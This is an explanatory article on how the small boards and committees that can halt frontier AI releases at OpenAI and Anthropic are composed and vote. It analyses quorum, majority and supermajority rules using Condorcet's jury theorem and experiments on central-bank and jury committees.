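# How small boards overseeing frontier AI vote: size, voting rules and turnover

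## Which boards can halt a frontier AI model, and how do they vote?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, and the companies that build them mostly decide for themselves when to release them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each given some power over that decision to a small group of people who do not manage the company. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business can stop a release, while trustees without a financial stake elect most of Anthropic's directors. An oversight board is a group of about three to twelve people with formal power over an AI developer's safety decisions, whether they sit as a full board, a committee or a trust.

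The work is part-time. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, runs the drug company Novartis. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, also advises the US government on AI standards. People in their position may have to decide whether to hold back a product that the company badly wants to sell, based on test results that experts interpret differently. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. That is about $180 million a day. Halting a new model would cost less than that, because the older ones would stay on sale. But Anthropic would still owe the payments it has contracted to make, which Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts at $70.7 billion for the twelve months after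 September 30.

A halt is a decision that stops or delays a release or a training run, the long computation that produces a model. A contested safety decision is a decision to halt, delay or restrict an AI system, or to remove its developer's leaders, that informed board members or powerful outsiders oppose. Only a handful of such decisions by AI oversight boards are public. Researchers have far more evidence on other small bodies that vote under uncertainty, such as the central-bank committees that set interest rates and the boards of ordinary companies, so much of what anyone can say about AI boards is inferred from them.

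### Quorum, majority and default

A vote is valid only if a minimum number of members, called the quorum, take part. If a committee of five has a quorum of three, two members meeting alone cannot decide anything, including whether to halt a release. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, which means three of five, four of six or four of seven. A supermajority is a required share above half, such as the two-thirds that OpenAI requires to remove its chief executive. Because votes are whole numbers, two-thirds means four votes on a board of five or six, and five on a board of seven. Moving from a simple majority to two-thirds therefore adds one vote on a board of five or seven, but none on a board of six.

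OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's corporation statute, if a board committee's governing documents don't set their own voting rules, a quorum is more than half of the committee's members, and a decision needs the votes of more than half of the members present. In a committee of five, three members can therefore meet, and two of them can decide for the whole committee. If the rules instead require a majority of all members, three must agree no matter how many attend, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

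The default is what happens if the board fails to reach the votes it needs. Suppose one of the committee's five members is away and the others split two against two. The tie allows the release if the company may release a model unless the committee votes to halt it, but blocks the release if the company needs the committee's approval first.

A board that decides on uncertain evidence can miss a hazard by letting a dangerous system go ahead, or raise a false alarm by halting a system that was safe enough. Suppose a halt requires four votes out of five instead of three, and members vote the same way under both rules. Halts supported by only three members no longer happen. This reduces false alarms, because some of those halts would have been mistaken, but it increases missed hazards, because others would have been justified. Where the company needs the board's approval to release a model, a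 higher threshold for approval has the opposite effect because it makes release harder.

These errors also harm different people. After a false alarm, the company loses sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, and its executives will notice within days. A missed hazard may hurt people who have nothing to do with the company, and the harm may take months to show.

A pivotal member is one whose change of vote would change the result. If a committee of five halts a release by three votes to two, each of the three is pivotal. If the vote is four to one, nobody is, and opponents of the halt would have to win over two people. The margin matters after the vote because a halt has to last as long as the danger does, through new evidence, complaints from executives and investors, and changes in the board's membership. If a simple majority can both impose and lift a halt, one changed mind may be enough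 to end it. OpenAI's board had the votes to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. The business is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the interests of shareholders. The Foundation controls the business and, according to Stokel-Walker, holds 26% of its equity.

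This arrangement dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object to the restructuring in exchange for a list of commitments. The two parties signed these as a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). Five of its numbered paragraphs most directly concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of the Foundation's board that oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models.

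Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when release would be allowed under the applicable risk thresholds, which are the limits OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is safe enough.

Under paragraph 9, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the business, and the two must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. That wording fits awkwardly with paragraph 11, which gives the committee the power to order a halt. The approval right suggests that a deadlocked committee would block a release, while the power to halt suggests that the release would go ahead unless the committee agreed to stop it. The contract may well settle the matter. OpenAI had to give it to the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't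 require OpenAI to publish it.

The process Stokel-Walker describes looks closer to a power to halt. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee is not part of this process, so if it does not meet, or meets and cannot agree, Altman's decision presumably holds.

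Under paragraph 8, the directors of the business and the members of the committee must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and they may not consider the financial interests of stockholders. The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can inspect a director's motives, but it gives directors who halt a model at the expense of revenue a written duty to cite. Directors of ordinary companies lack that defense. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, where even directors who thought Musk the wrong owner would have breached their duties by refusing so high an offer.

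Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Bret Taylor chairs both. This overlap would matter most if executives defied a halt. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, so it would have to enforce the committee's order. Directors with seats on both boards would then be judging a board they serve on. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

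Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair does not sit on the board of the business. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. A person who is not a director of the business does not automatically see its papers, so paragraph 10 lets Kolter attend every meeting of its board and committees and receive whatever its directors receive, including anything extra on AI safety. Paragraph 14 required at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI promised everyone who sits on both boards annual training on the duties of each seat, given by the business's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

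Shortly before the year was up, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano as one of its directors, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the board of the business. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. He remains an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates frontier models, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Paragraph 14 refers to a "current" director, and Christiano was new, so whether he fills that slot depends on how one reads the word. The Foundation linked his appointment to the 2025 commitments in general but did not cite the paragraph.

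The committee probably has five members now. OpenAI named four in September 2024: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If none of them has left, Christiano is the fifth, but the Foundation didn't say how many members the committee had when it announced him.

The number of votes the five-member committee needs to halt a model is not public. The memorandum sets no quorum or voting rule for the committee, and cites a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024 for the committee's general authority. If Delaware's default rule applies, three members make a quorum and two of them could halt a release. If the resolution or the nonprofit's bylaws require more votes, a halt could take four or all five. The number needed to lift a halt is not public either. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee's order would survive the loss of one supporter. Aprill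 complained more generally to Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law requires companies like OpenAI to disclose so little.

The committee's powers are better protected than its membership. OpenAI promised in paragraph 11 of the memorandum that the committee "will continue to have" its authority to halt, although the same paragraph allows material changes if the Foundation notifies the attorney general in advance. Notice is weaker protection than consent, but neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Apart from the rules about the chair, these protections don't cover who sits on the committee, so the Foundation could replace a member without telling the attorney general beforehand.

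### Anthropic's board and the trust that elects it

No Anthropic committee has a publicized power, like the SSC's, to halt a release. Authority rests with the board of directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of its members. The trustees own Class T stock, which carries no claim on profits but lets them elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the first design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at the start and eventually three. Anthropic promised at the time that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust elects four.

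Anthropic's public offering of shares closed on November 20, 2026, and a new charter took effect with it (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the certificate of incorporation in force that October, the document that fixed the company's share classes and their votes. Holders of common stock elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Narasimhan held three of the trust's four seats, and the fourth was vacant.

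The final prospectus, which Zinner summarizes, keeps the board's seven seats and the trust's four, one of which requires additional approval. Shareholders now elect the other three in a general vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of that vote. If the founders agree, they can fill all three seats whatever other shareholders want. Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, have no vote on these seats because their shares don't carry a general vote.

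If the three directors whom the founders can elect want to release a model and the trust's directors want to halt it, the trust's side wins four to three, but only if all four of its seats are filled and all four directors agree. The trustees do not vote on releases and can act only through the directors they choose, or by removing a director and electing another. They do get advance warning of some steps. For instance, according to loops, the October certificate required the company to tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trustees time to press their directors to object.

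It is unclear whether a release would come before the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a question. If Anthropic's management can release a model without asking the board, the release goes ahead by default, and directors who want to halt it must first get the matter onto the agenda.

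Anthropic's directors also work under a looser duty than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists, on the cover of the preliminary prospectus, three things the company must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's directors must set aside stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. Anthropic's directors may weigh them, and two directors could balance the same three interests in good faith and vote on opposite sides. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test of such a structure comes when the public benefit starts to cost money.

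Before the offering, the chief executive had a casting vote to break ties among the directors, loops explains, as long as he was a director himself and had no conflict of interest in the matter. With seven seats, the board could tie only if a director was absent or abstained, or if a seat was empty. In October the trust had left one of its seats empty. If the board had split three to three on halting a model, the chief executive would have cast the deciding vote on his own company's model, unless his role counted as a conflict of interest. Zinner's account of the final prospectus covers the election of directors but not ties, so it does not show whether this clause survived.

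Another special rule was already gone from the version of the certificate that loops describes. In earlier versions, certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed the approval of either the preferred investors' director or 61% of all directors. On a board of five, 61% means four votes, so the three directors whom the trust was due to elect could not have approved those decisions without the investors' director or one other director.

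The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of October 27, 2026, lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic said the trust had appointed him. loops infers that the trust also appointed Liddell, since other shareholders had filled every remaining seat. Because a majority of two is two, the committee can act only if both members agree, unless its own rules differ. The Reuters report doesn't describe any committee power to halt a release. If both members wanted a halt, they would supply two of the four votes that the full board needs.

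The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, but must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, so she can learn of a new trustee before the appointment takes effect, though the notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto. An ordinary listed company would have to fill this committee with independent directors, but KSL's report explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

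Frazier called choosing five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Mowshowitz is more doubtful about their expertise, and calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also reads the filing to mean that the founders and the employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust keeps its majority on the board only as long as at least one of those groups declines to overrule it.

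### The bodies compared

| Body | Size | Who chooses the members | Power over a release | Known voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Probably five | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Can require safety measures, up to a halt | None public |
| Anthropic's board of directors | Seven seats | The trust elects four; a general shareholder vote, in which the founders hold 50.1%, elects three | General authority over the company; no known rule that releases need its approval | Simple majority; the chief executive broke ties before the public offering, and the rule since then is unclear |
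| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Two | Anthropic's board | No known power to halt | None known; a majority of two is both members |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five positions, one vacant in November 2026 | The trustees | None directly; elects and removes four directors | Majority vote to appoint trustees |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) do not appear to have a comparable body. Google DeepMind reviews its models through councils of its own staff. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts on the company's social networks, not on the release of AI models.

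## Do larger boards make better decisions?

A larger board is more likely than a smaller one to decide correctly if its members judge the evidence independently and each works as hard as they would on a smaller board. AI oversight boards will struggle to meet either condition, because their members rely heavily on the company's own staff for evidence and hold other jobs. Five members are probably better than two or three, but the case for more than five is much weaker.

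### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how the accuracy of a majority depends on the size of the group. Suppose a board must choose between two options, such as halting a model and releasing it, and one of them is right. Each member picks the right option with probability p, the members' errors are independent of one another, and the board follows the majority. For an odd number of members n, the probability that the board is right is

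P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The formula adds the probabilities of every result in which most members are right.

If three members are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, which adds another 44.1%. The board is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five members the figure is 83.7%, and with seven it is 87.4%. Going from one member to three adds 8.4 percentage points, from three to five 5.3, and from five to seven 3.7.

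Maier explains in *How Central Banks Take Decisions*, a review of research on committees, that a board's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows, as long as each member is right more than half the time. If members are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the board less accurate. For example, if each member is right 40% of the time, a board of three reaches the right decision 35.2% of the time and a board of seven 29.0%.

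Choosing better members can improve decisions more than adding seats. In *Committee structure and its implications for monetary policy decision-making*, Berk and Bierut (2003) applied the same formula to central-bank committees of nine, 19 and 29 people and found that members' skill affected decisions much more than their number did. This also holds for small boards: three members who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct majority decision 89.6% of the time, more often than seven members who are each right 70% of the time.

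### When members share the same errors

The theorem's strongest assumption is that errors are independent. If all seven directors repeat one staff scientist's opinion, the board is exactly as accurate as that scientist.

A less extreme case shows how quickly the benefit fades. Suppose all members read the same briefing on a model's risks. The briefing is sound four times in five, and each member then has an 80% chance of being right. It is misleading one time in five, perhaps because the tests missed a dangerous ability, and each member then has a 30% chance of being right. On average, each member is still right 70% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7.

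| Members | Right, with independent errors | Right, with the shared briefing | Right when the briefing misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.9% | 12.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.4% | 9.9% |

Going from three members to seven now adds about four points instead of nine, and no board of any size reaches 81%. This happens even though the correlation between any two members in this example is only about 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. When the briefing misleads, a larger board does worse, because adding members makes a wrong majority more likely.

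A board can also lose independent judgment when members settle their votes in advance. Berk and Bierut modeled a subgroup that meets before the full committee and votes as a bloc if enough of its members agree. With equally skilled members and a simple majority, this made decisions slightly but consistently worse, because the bloc's votes didn't reflect what its dissenters knew. The loss can be larger on a small board. If three members of a board of five always vote the way most of the three prefer, the other two never affect the result, and the board's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 78.4%, the same as a board of three.

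### What extra members cost

When one member uncovers evidence, the whole board benefits, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Sibert (2006), in *Central Banking by Committee*, reviewed studies of groups and found that individual effort falls as a group grows, unless others can identify and evaluate each person's contribution. In an experiment that Maier describes, Henningsen, Cruz and Miller gave 189 people information for a decision they expected to make either alone or in a group of four or eight. Those who expected to decide alone remembered more of what they had read.

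A small drop in effort is enough to cancel the benefit of two more seats. If seven members are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right 83.2% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of five members at 70%. Nobody has measured how much less effort directors overseeing AI make on a larger board, but a three-point drop in accuracy seems plausible for people with demanding jobs elsewhere.

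Maier suggests having each member privately write down a preference and the main arguments for it before the meeting. This forces members to prepare, and the committee could publish the notes later.

Larger boards also leave less time for each person to speak. In a one-hour discussion, five members get 12 minutes each and ten get six. Size may also affect how members talk to each other. *Determinants of the Size of a Monetary Policy Committee* (Erhart and Vasquez-Paz, 2008) cites an experiment by Fay, who found that groups of five talked in short turns and interrupted one another, while in groups of ten a dominant speaker tended to deliver a monologue. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar reason for keeping its interest-rate committee at nine, telling a parliamentary committee in 2007 that "a very large body is simply too big to have a sensible discussion".

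Larger boards also take longer to agree. Helge Berger has argued that members of larger committees spend more time learning each other's views in one-on-one conversations. Five people form ten pairs and seven form 21, so adding two members to a board of five more than doubles the number of possible private conversations.

According to work by Oakley and colleagues that Maier summarizes, the dominant partner in a team of two wins most arguments whether right or wrong, and teams of more than five tend to have at least one passive member. In an older experiment, Slater gave analytical problems to 24 groups of two to seven male undergraduates and asked them whether their group was too large or too small. Students in groups of five were the most comfortable with their group's size, but that is weak evidence of whether they solved the problems.

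In the discussion-paper version of *Central Banking by Committee*, Sibert drew on research of this sort to conclude that the ideal central bank committee may not have many more than five members, and that it should publish their votes. She based this judgment on a varied literature in which many of the experiments involved simple tasks such as clapping or shouting, so it can't show whether five members are better than six or seven.

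### Experiments with groups of four, five and eight

Economists have tested committees on tasks closer to a board's work. Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve with the impression that committees were slow to act. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) reports two experiments that tested this, each with 20 groups of five, mostly Princeton students.

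In one experiment, a computer drew balls from a virtual urn that began half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one color, and students had to say which color. They earned 60 points for a right answer and lost a point for each draw they waited after the change. Students were right 84.3% of the time alone and 89.3% of the time in groups. Groups waited 6.6 draws on average and individuals 6.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

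In the other experiment, students set interest rates in a simulated economy for 20 quarters. They had to notice and respond to a hidden shock that pushed the economy off course. Their first move was in the right direction 84.3% of the time when they played alone (coincidentally the same figure as in the urn experiment) and 90.5% of the time in groups.

Condorcet's formula predicts that five people who are each right 84.3% of the time, with independent errors, will produce a correct majority 97.0% of the time. The groups achieved less than half of that improvement. One likely reason is that all five students watched the same screen, so an unlucky run of balls misled them all. Discussion may also have spread mistakes between students. Directors who all read the same test results can be misled together in much the same way.

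In *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), the Bank of England economists Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot found a much larger advantage for groups. They had 170 students at the London School of Economics play a similar interest-rate game in 34 committees of five. Each student played four rounds alone, then eight as a committee member, then four more alone. In the committee rounds, every member proposed an interest rate and the computer applied the middle one. Committees averaged 68 points out of 100 and individuals 41.

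Part of that gap reflects practice. The students were beginners in their first solo rounds, and by the last four they averaged 51. The voting method explains another part. Some students scored far below zero when playing alone, but committees adopted the middle proposal, so a single extreme one had little effect. A majority vote on a halt gives the same protection against one badly mistaken member. Even so, committees did better than their median member had done alone, which the economists attribute to members learning from one another. This learning didn't require conversation. Committees that could talk scored 67, and those that could only see each other's votes scored 69, a difference that was not statistically significant.

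Every committee in these experiments had five members, so the results can show only that five people do better than one. Lombardelli and colleagues state that their research does not address committee size. In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan tested the effect of size with 252 students at Berkeley, who played the interest-rate game in 21 groups of four and 21 groups of eight. Each group played 12 rounds together, and its members played alone before and after.

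The groups of eight scored 2.3 points more on a scale of 100. Some of that advantage was luck in who joined which group, and it fell to 1.3 points after adjusting for the members' scores when playing alone. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 12 if group size had no effect. Ability mattered far more than group size, which alone explained 3% of the variation in scores. Adding the members' average ability raised this to 24%.

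Larger groups were no faster to respond to the shock and no more likely to move in the right direction. They changed interest rates slightly less often, by about 0.27 changes per game from an average of 2.25. Each change took half a point off the final score, so fewer penalties account for only about a tenth of their 1.3-point advantage. The rest may have come from steadier policy. The effect in the experiment was small, but an AI board might also benefit from changing course less often, since a halt that the board reverses and reimposes every few weeks offers little protection.

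Blinder and Morgan offer two possible reasons why doubling the group from four to eight helped so little. The best size might be in between, perhaps six, making four slightly too small and eight slightly too large. Or the two sizes might be too similar to show a difference. They also point out that every student did the same job, whereas members of real committees often specialize, in which case adding members may keep helping up to a larger size.

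### What central banks and companies can show

Central-bank committees make consequential decisions and vary widely in size. *Elements of Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Design* (Vandenbussche, 2006) cites a study in which they ranged from three to 18 members. Erhart and Vasquez-Paz surveyed 85 central banks in 2006 and found an average of seven members. Odd numbers were more common than even ones, presumably because they make ties less likely.

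Berger and Nitsch (2010), in *Too Many Cooks?*, compared inflation in more than 30 countries between 1960 and 2006 with the size of each country's committee in the previous year. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide events such as oil-price shocks. They found no straight-line relationship between size and inflation, but when they allowed for a curve, inflation was lowest with about five to nine members.

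That range fits the experiments, but it doesn't show that changing the size of a committee would change inflation. Because the estimate is adjusted for lasting differences between countries, it depends on countries whose committees grew or shrank, and sizes rarely changed much. When they did, other things often changed too. In May 1997, Britain moved the power to set interest rates from one politician, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, to an independent committee at the Bank of England, so size and independence changed together. Berger and Nitsch had data on central-bank independence and could adjust for it, but a government newly determined to control inflation may reform its central bank and cut its deficit in the same year.

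The economy may also influence the size of the committee. Erhart and Vasquez-Paz found that committee size varied with the size of the currency area and the stability of its economy, and they argue that countries facing more uncertainty need more members. If unstable countries choose larger committees, high inflation and large committees will occur together even if the extra members do no harm. Erhart and Vasquez-Paz also base their estimates of the ideal size on what central banks do, so the estimates are right only if most central banks have already chosen well. Berger and Nitsch make this point about research of this kind.

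The evidence against very small committees is even weaker. Erhart, Lehment and Vasquez-Paz found that inflation was more volatile in countries whose committees had fewer than five members. Berger and Nitsch note that only eight of the 75 countries in that study had such committees. Most of the eight were small countries, whose inflation may be more volatile for other reasons.

Yermack found in 1996 that large US industrial companies with larger boards had lower market values. Two years later, Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells found a similar pattern in small Finnish firms. This could be because large boards are slow, or because their members leave hard questions to someone else. Coles, Daniel and Naveen replied that complex firms do better with larger boards. A company in several industries needs advice on more subjects than a company with one product, and a small board may lack the knowledge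 to give it. These findings can both be true, because larger boards could benefit some companies even if companies with larger boards are worth less on average.

Neither finding shows what would happen if a company added a director. A company whose value has already fallen may add directors to satisfy its lenders or angry shareholders, which would produce Yermack's pattern even if board size had no effect on value. A company that grew by buying others may have both a low market value and a large board. The reply has a similar problem, because a complex company that is doing well can recruit directors more easily, so its success could explain its larger board. A convincing test would need boards that changed size for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, such as a new law or a director's sudden death.

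Market value would be a poor measure of how well an AI oversight board makes decisions, even if the cause were clear. A board that did its job by halting a dangerous but profitable model might lower the company's value.

### Boards of two to seven that rely on company staff

Suppose that Anthropic's two-member safety and risk committee could halt a release, but only if both members voted to do so. If each member judged both dangerous and safe systems correctly 70% of the time, independently of the other, the committee would halt 49% of dangerous systems, whereas one member deciding alone would halt 70%. It would also halt 9% of safe systems instead of 30%. If dangerous and safe systems were equally common, the committee would be right 70% of the time, the same as one member, so adding the second member would make halts less frequent without improving accuracy.

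OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which probably has five members, is close to the size Sibert recommends. On a board of seven, like Anthropic's, the last two seats add only about one percentage point in the shared-briefing example. They could add more if the people in them know things the other members don't. For instance, a specialist in biological weapons may notice that a test was too easy, while three more business executives would probably all miss it.

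Better evidence would help more than extra members. If the briefing in the example were sound 90% of the time instead of 80%, a board of three would be right 82.8% of the time, more often than a board of any size could be with the original briefing. An outside laboratory that runs its own tests could improve the evidence in this way if its errors differ from those of the company's staff. A board could also ask for the raw results and the objections of staff who disagreed with the summary, but at least one member would need to read them.

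The experiments probably overstate how well such boards will do. The students saw their score after every round, so they could find out which ideas worked, but a board that halts a model may never learn whether the model was dangerous. The students also had no employer pressing them for an answer. They shared a single score, whereas directors may disagree about how many false alarms to accept to prevent one disaster.

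Groups in these experiments needed about as many observations as individuals to reach a decision. Blinder and Morgan didn't time the students, but they were quite certain that groups took longer. They considered this unimportant for interest rates, where a few more hours of discussion do no harm. It matters more for an AI board that has to vote before a planned release, especially if the model is released by default when the members haven't voted in time.

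## What do majority, supermajority and unanimity rules make easy or hard?

A voting rule favors the default, which is the outcome that stands when a vote falls short. On a five-member committee that needs four votes to halt a model's release, any two members can let it go ahead. If the four votes are instead needed to approve the release, any two can block it. Outsiders therefore need to know both the threshold and the default to tell which outcome the rule favors.

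### Five members and five thresholds

Suppose five members vote independently, each with a 0.7 probability of voting to halt a dangerous model and a 0.2 probability of voting to halt a safe one. The formula behind Condorcet's theorem then gives the chance of a halt under each rule.

| Votes needed to halt | Equivalent number needed to release | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|---|
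| 1 | 5 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 97% | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 84% | 6% |
| 4 | 2 | 53% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 17% | 0.03% |

The second column assumes that all five members vote, since an absence helps the default.

If a halt requires four votes instead of three, the committee halts almost no safe models but lets through 47% of dangerous ones, up from 16%. If it requires only two votes, the committee lets through 3% of dangerous models but halts about one safe model in four.

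The best threshold depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse it is to miss one than to halt a safe one. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Lowering the threshold from three votes to two halts 13 more of those 100, along with 184 more of the 900 safe ones. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least 14 times as bad as halting a safe one. A single vote should be enough if that ratio is more than 130, while requiring four votes makes sense only if it is less than 1.5. If just one model in 100 is dangerous, the ratio must be about 153 to justify the two-vote rule.

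A ratio of 14 seems low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and high for one that sometimes gives bad tax advice. A committee could reasonably let two members halt a release over a biological weapons risk but require three for lesser faults.

The calculations above assume that members vote independently, but members who read the same briefing don't. In the earlier example, the briefing is sound four times in five. If the model is dangerous, each member votes to halt it with probability 0.8 after a sound briefing and 0.3 after a misleading one, which still averages 0.7. The committee then halts the model 89% of the time if two votes suffice, 79% with three, 60% with four and 26% with five. These figures are closer together than those in the table, so the choice of threshold matters less. If all five members always voted alike, it wouldn't matter. A two-vote rule protects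 against a missed hazard only if at least two members are likely to notice what the others overlook.

### Members who ask when their vote will count

Votes can also depend on one another because members think strategically. The table assumes that each member votes as their own evidence suggests. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a theoretical paper on juries, that voting this way may not be rational even when all members want the right result.

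A member's vote changes the result only when it is pivotal, meaning that the other votes leave the result undecided. A member who cares about the result should therefore consider only what is probably true in that case. If a halt requires all five votes, a member is pivotal only when the other four vote to halt, and four votes to halt are strong evidence of danger.

Suppose dangerous and safe models are equally common and the two errors are equally bad. One member's own evidence points to safety. If the other four have followed their evidence and voted to halt, the odds that the model is dangerous are

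(0.7 / 0.2)⁴ × (0.3 / 0.8) ≈ 56 to 1.

The member should vote to halt, against their own evidence. In every other case the vote does not change the outcome, so voting to halt does no harm.

But all five members can reason like this, and the more they do, the less each vote reveals. Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out the equilibrium, the pattern of voting in which no member would gain by being the only one to change how they vote. Members with evidence of danger always vote to halt, and members with evidence of safety sometimes do too, about 62% of the time with the numbers here. The board then halts 54% of dangerous models and 16% of safe ones. A simple majority makes both errors less often, halting 84% of dangerous models and 6% of safe ones.

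Simple majority avoids the problem in this example because a member whose vote decides the outcome learns only that the other four split two against two. That split is weak evidence either way, so members do best to vote on their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also showed that as a jury grows, the risks of convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one both shrink toward zero under any rule short of unanimity, but under unanimity the risk of convicting an innocent person never disappears.

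The same reasoning weakens a rule that every member must approve a release. If five members each voted on their own evidence, the board would release only 0.2% of dangerous models. But the vote of a member who sees signs of danger decides the outcome only if the other four have approved the model, in which case the odds are about 14 to one that it is safe. A real director might think, less formally, that four capable colleagues can't all have missed something. In equilibrium, members with evidence of danger approve about half the time, and the board releases 13% of dangerous models and blocks 40% of safe ones.

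### Experiments with and without discussion

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested whether people vote this way. Groups of three or six students had to work out which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student saw one ball drawn from the chosen jar, and seven of the ten balls in each jar matched the jar's color. Under the unanimity rule, the group's answer was one particular jar if everyone voted for it, and the other jar if anyone did not.

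The theory predicts that students whose ball pointed to the default jar would vote against the default, and so against their own evidence, 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. They actually did so a little over a third of the time in groups of three and almost half the time in groups of six.

The groups' decisions fit the theory less well. They made the equivalent of a wrongful conviction less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results by assuming that people make errors, especially when an error has little effect on their payoff. A single stray vote prevents a unanimous decision, so errors push the group toward the default. If an AI board had to be unanimous to halt a model's release, one confused or stubborn member would be enough to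 let the release go ahead.

In the theory and the basic version of the experiment, people vote without talking first, which no board does. Peter Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, argued that members who want the same result can take a straw poll, learn what everyone has seen, and then vote on the combined evidence. Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv (2007) proved in *Deliberative Voting* that once members can talk, every threshold short of unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible, because members can agree on what to do and then all vote for it.

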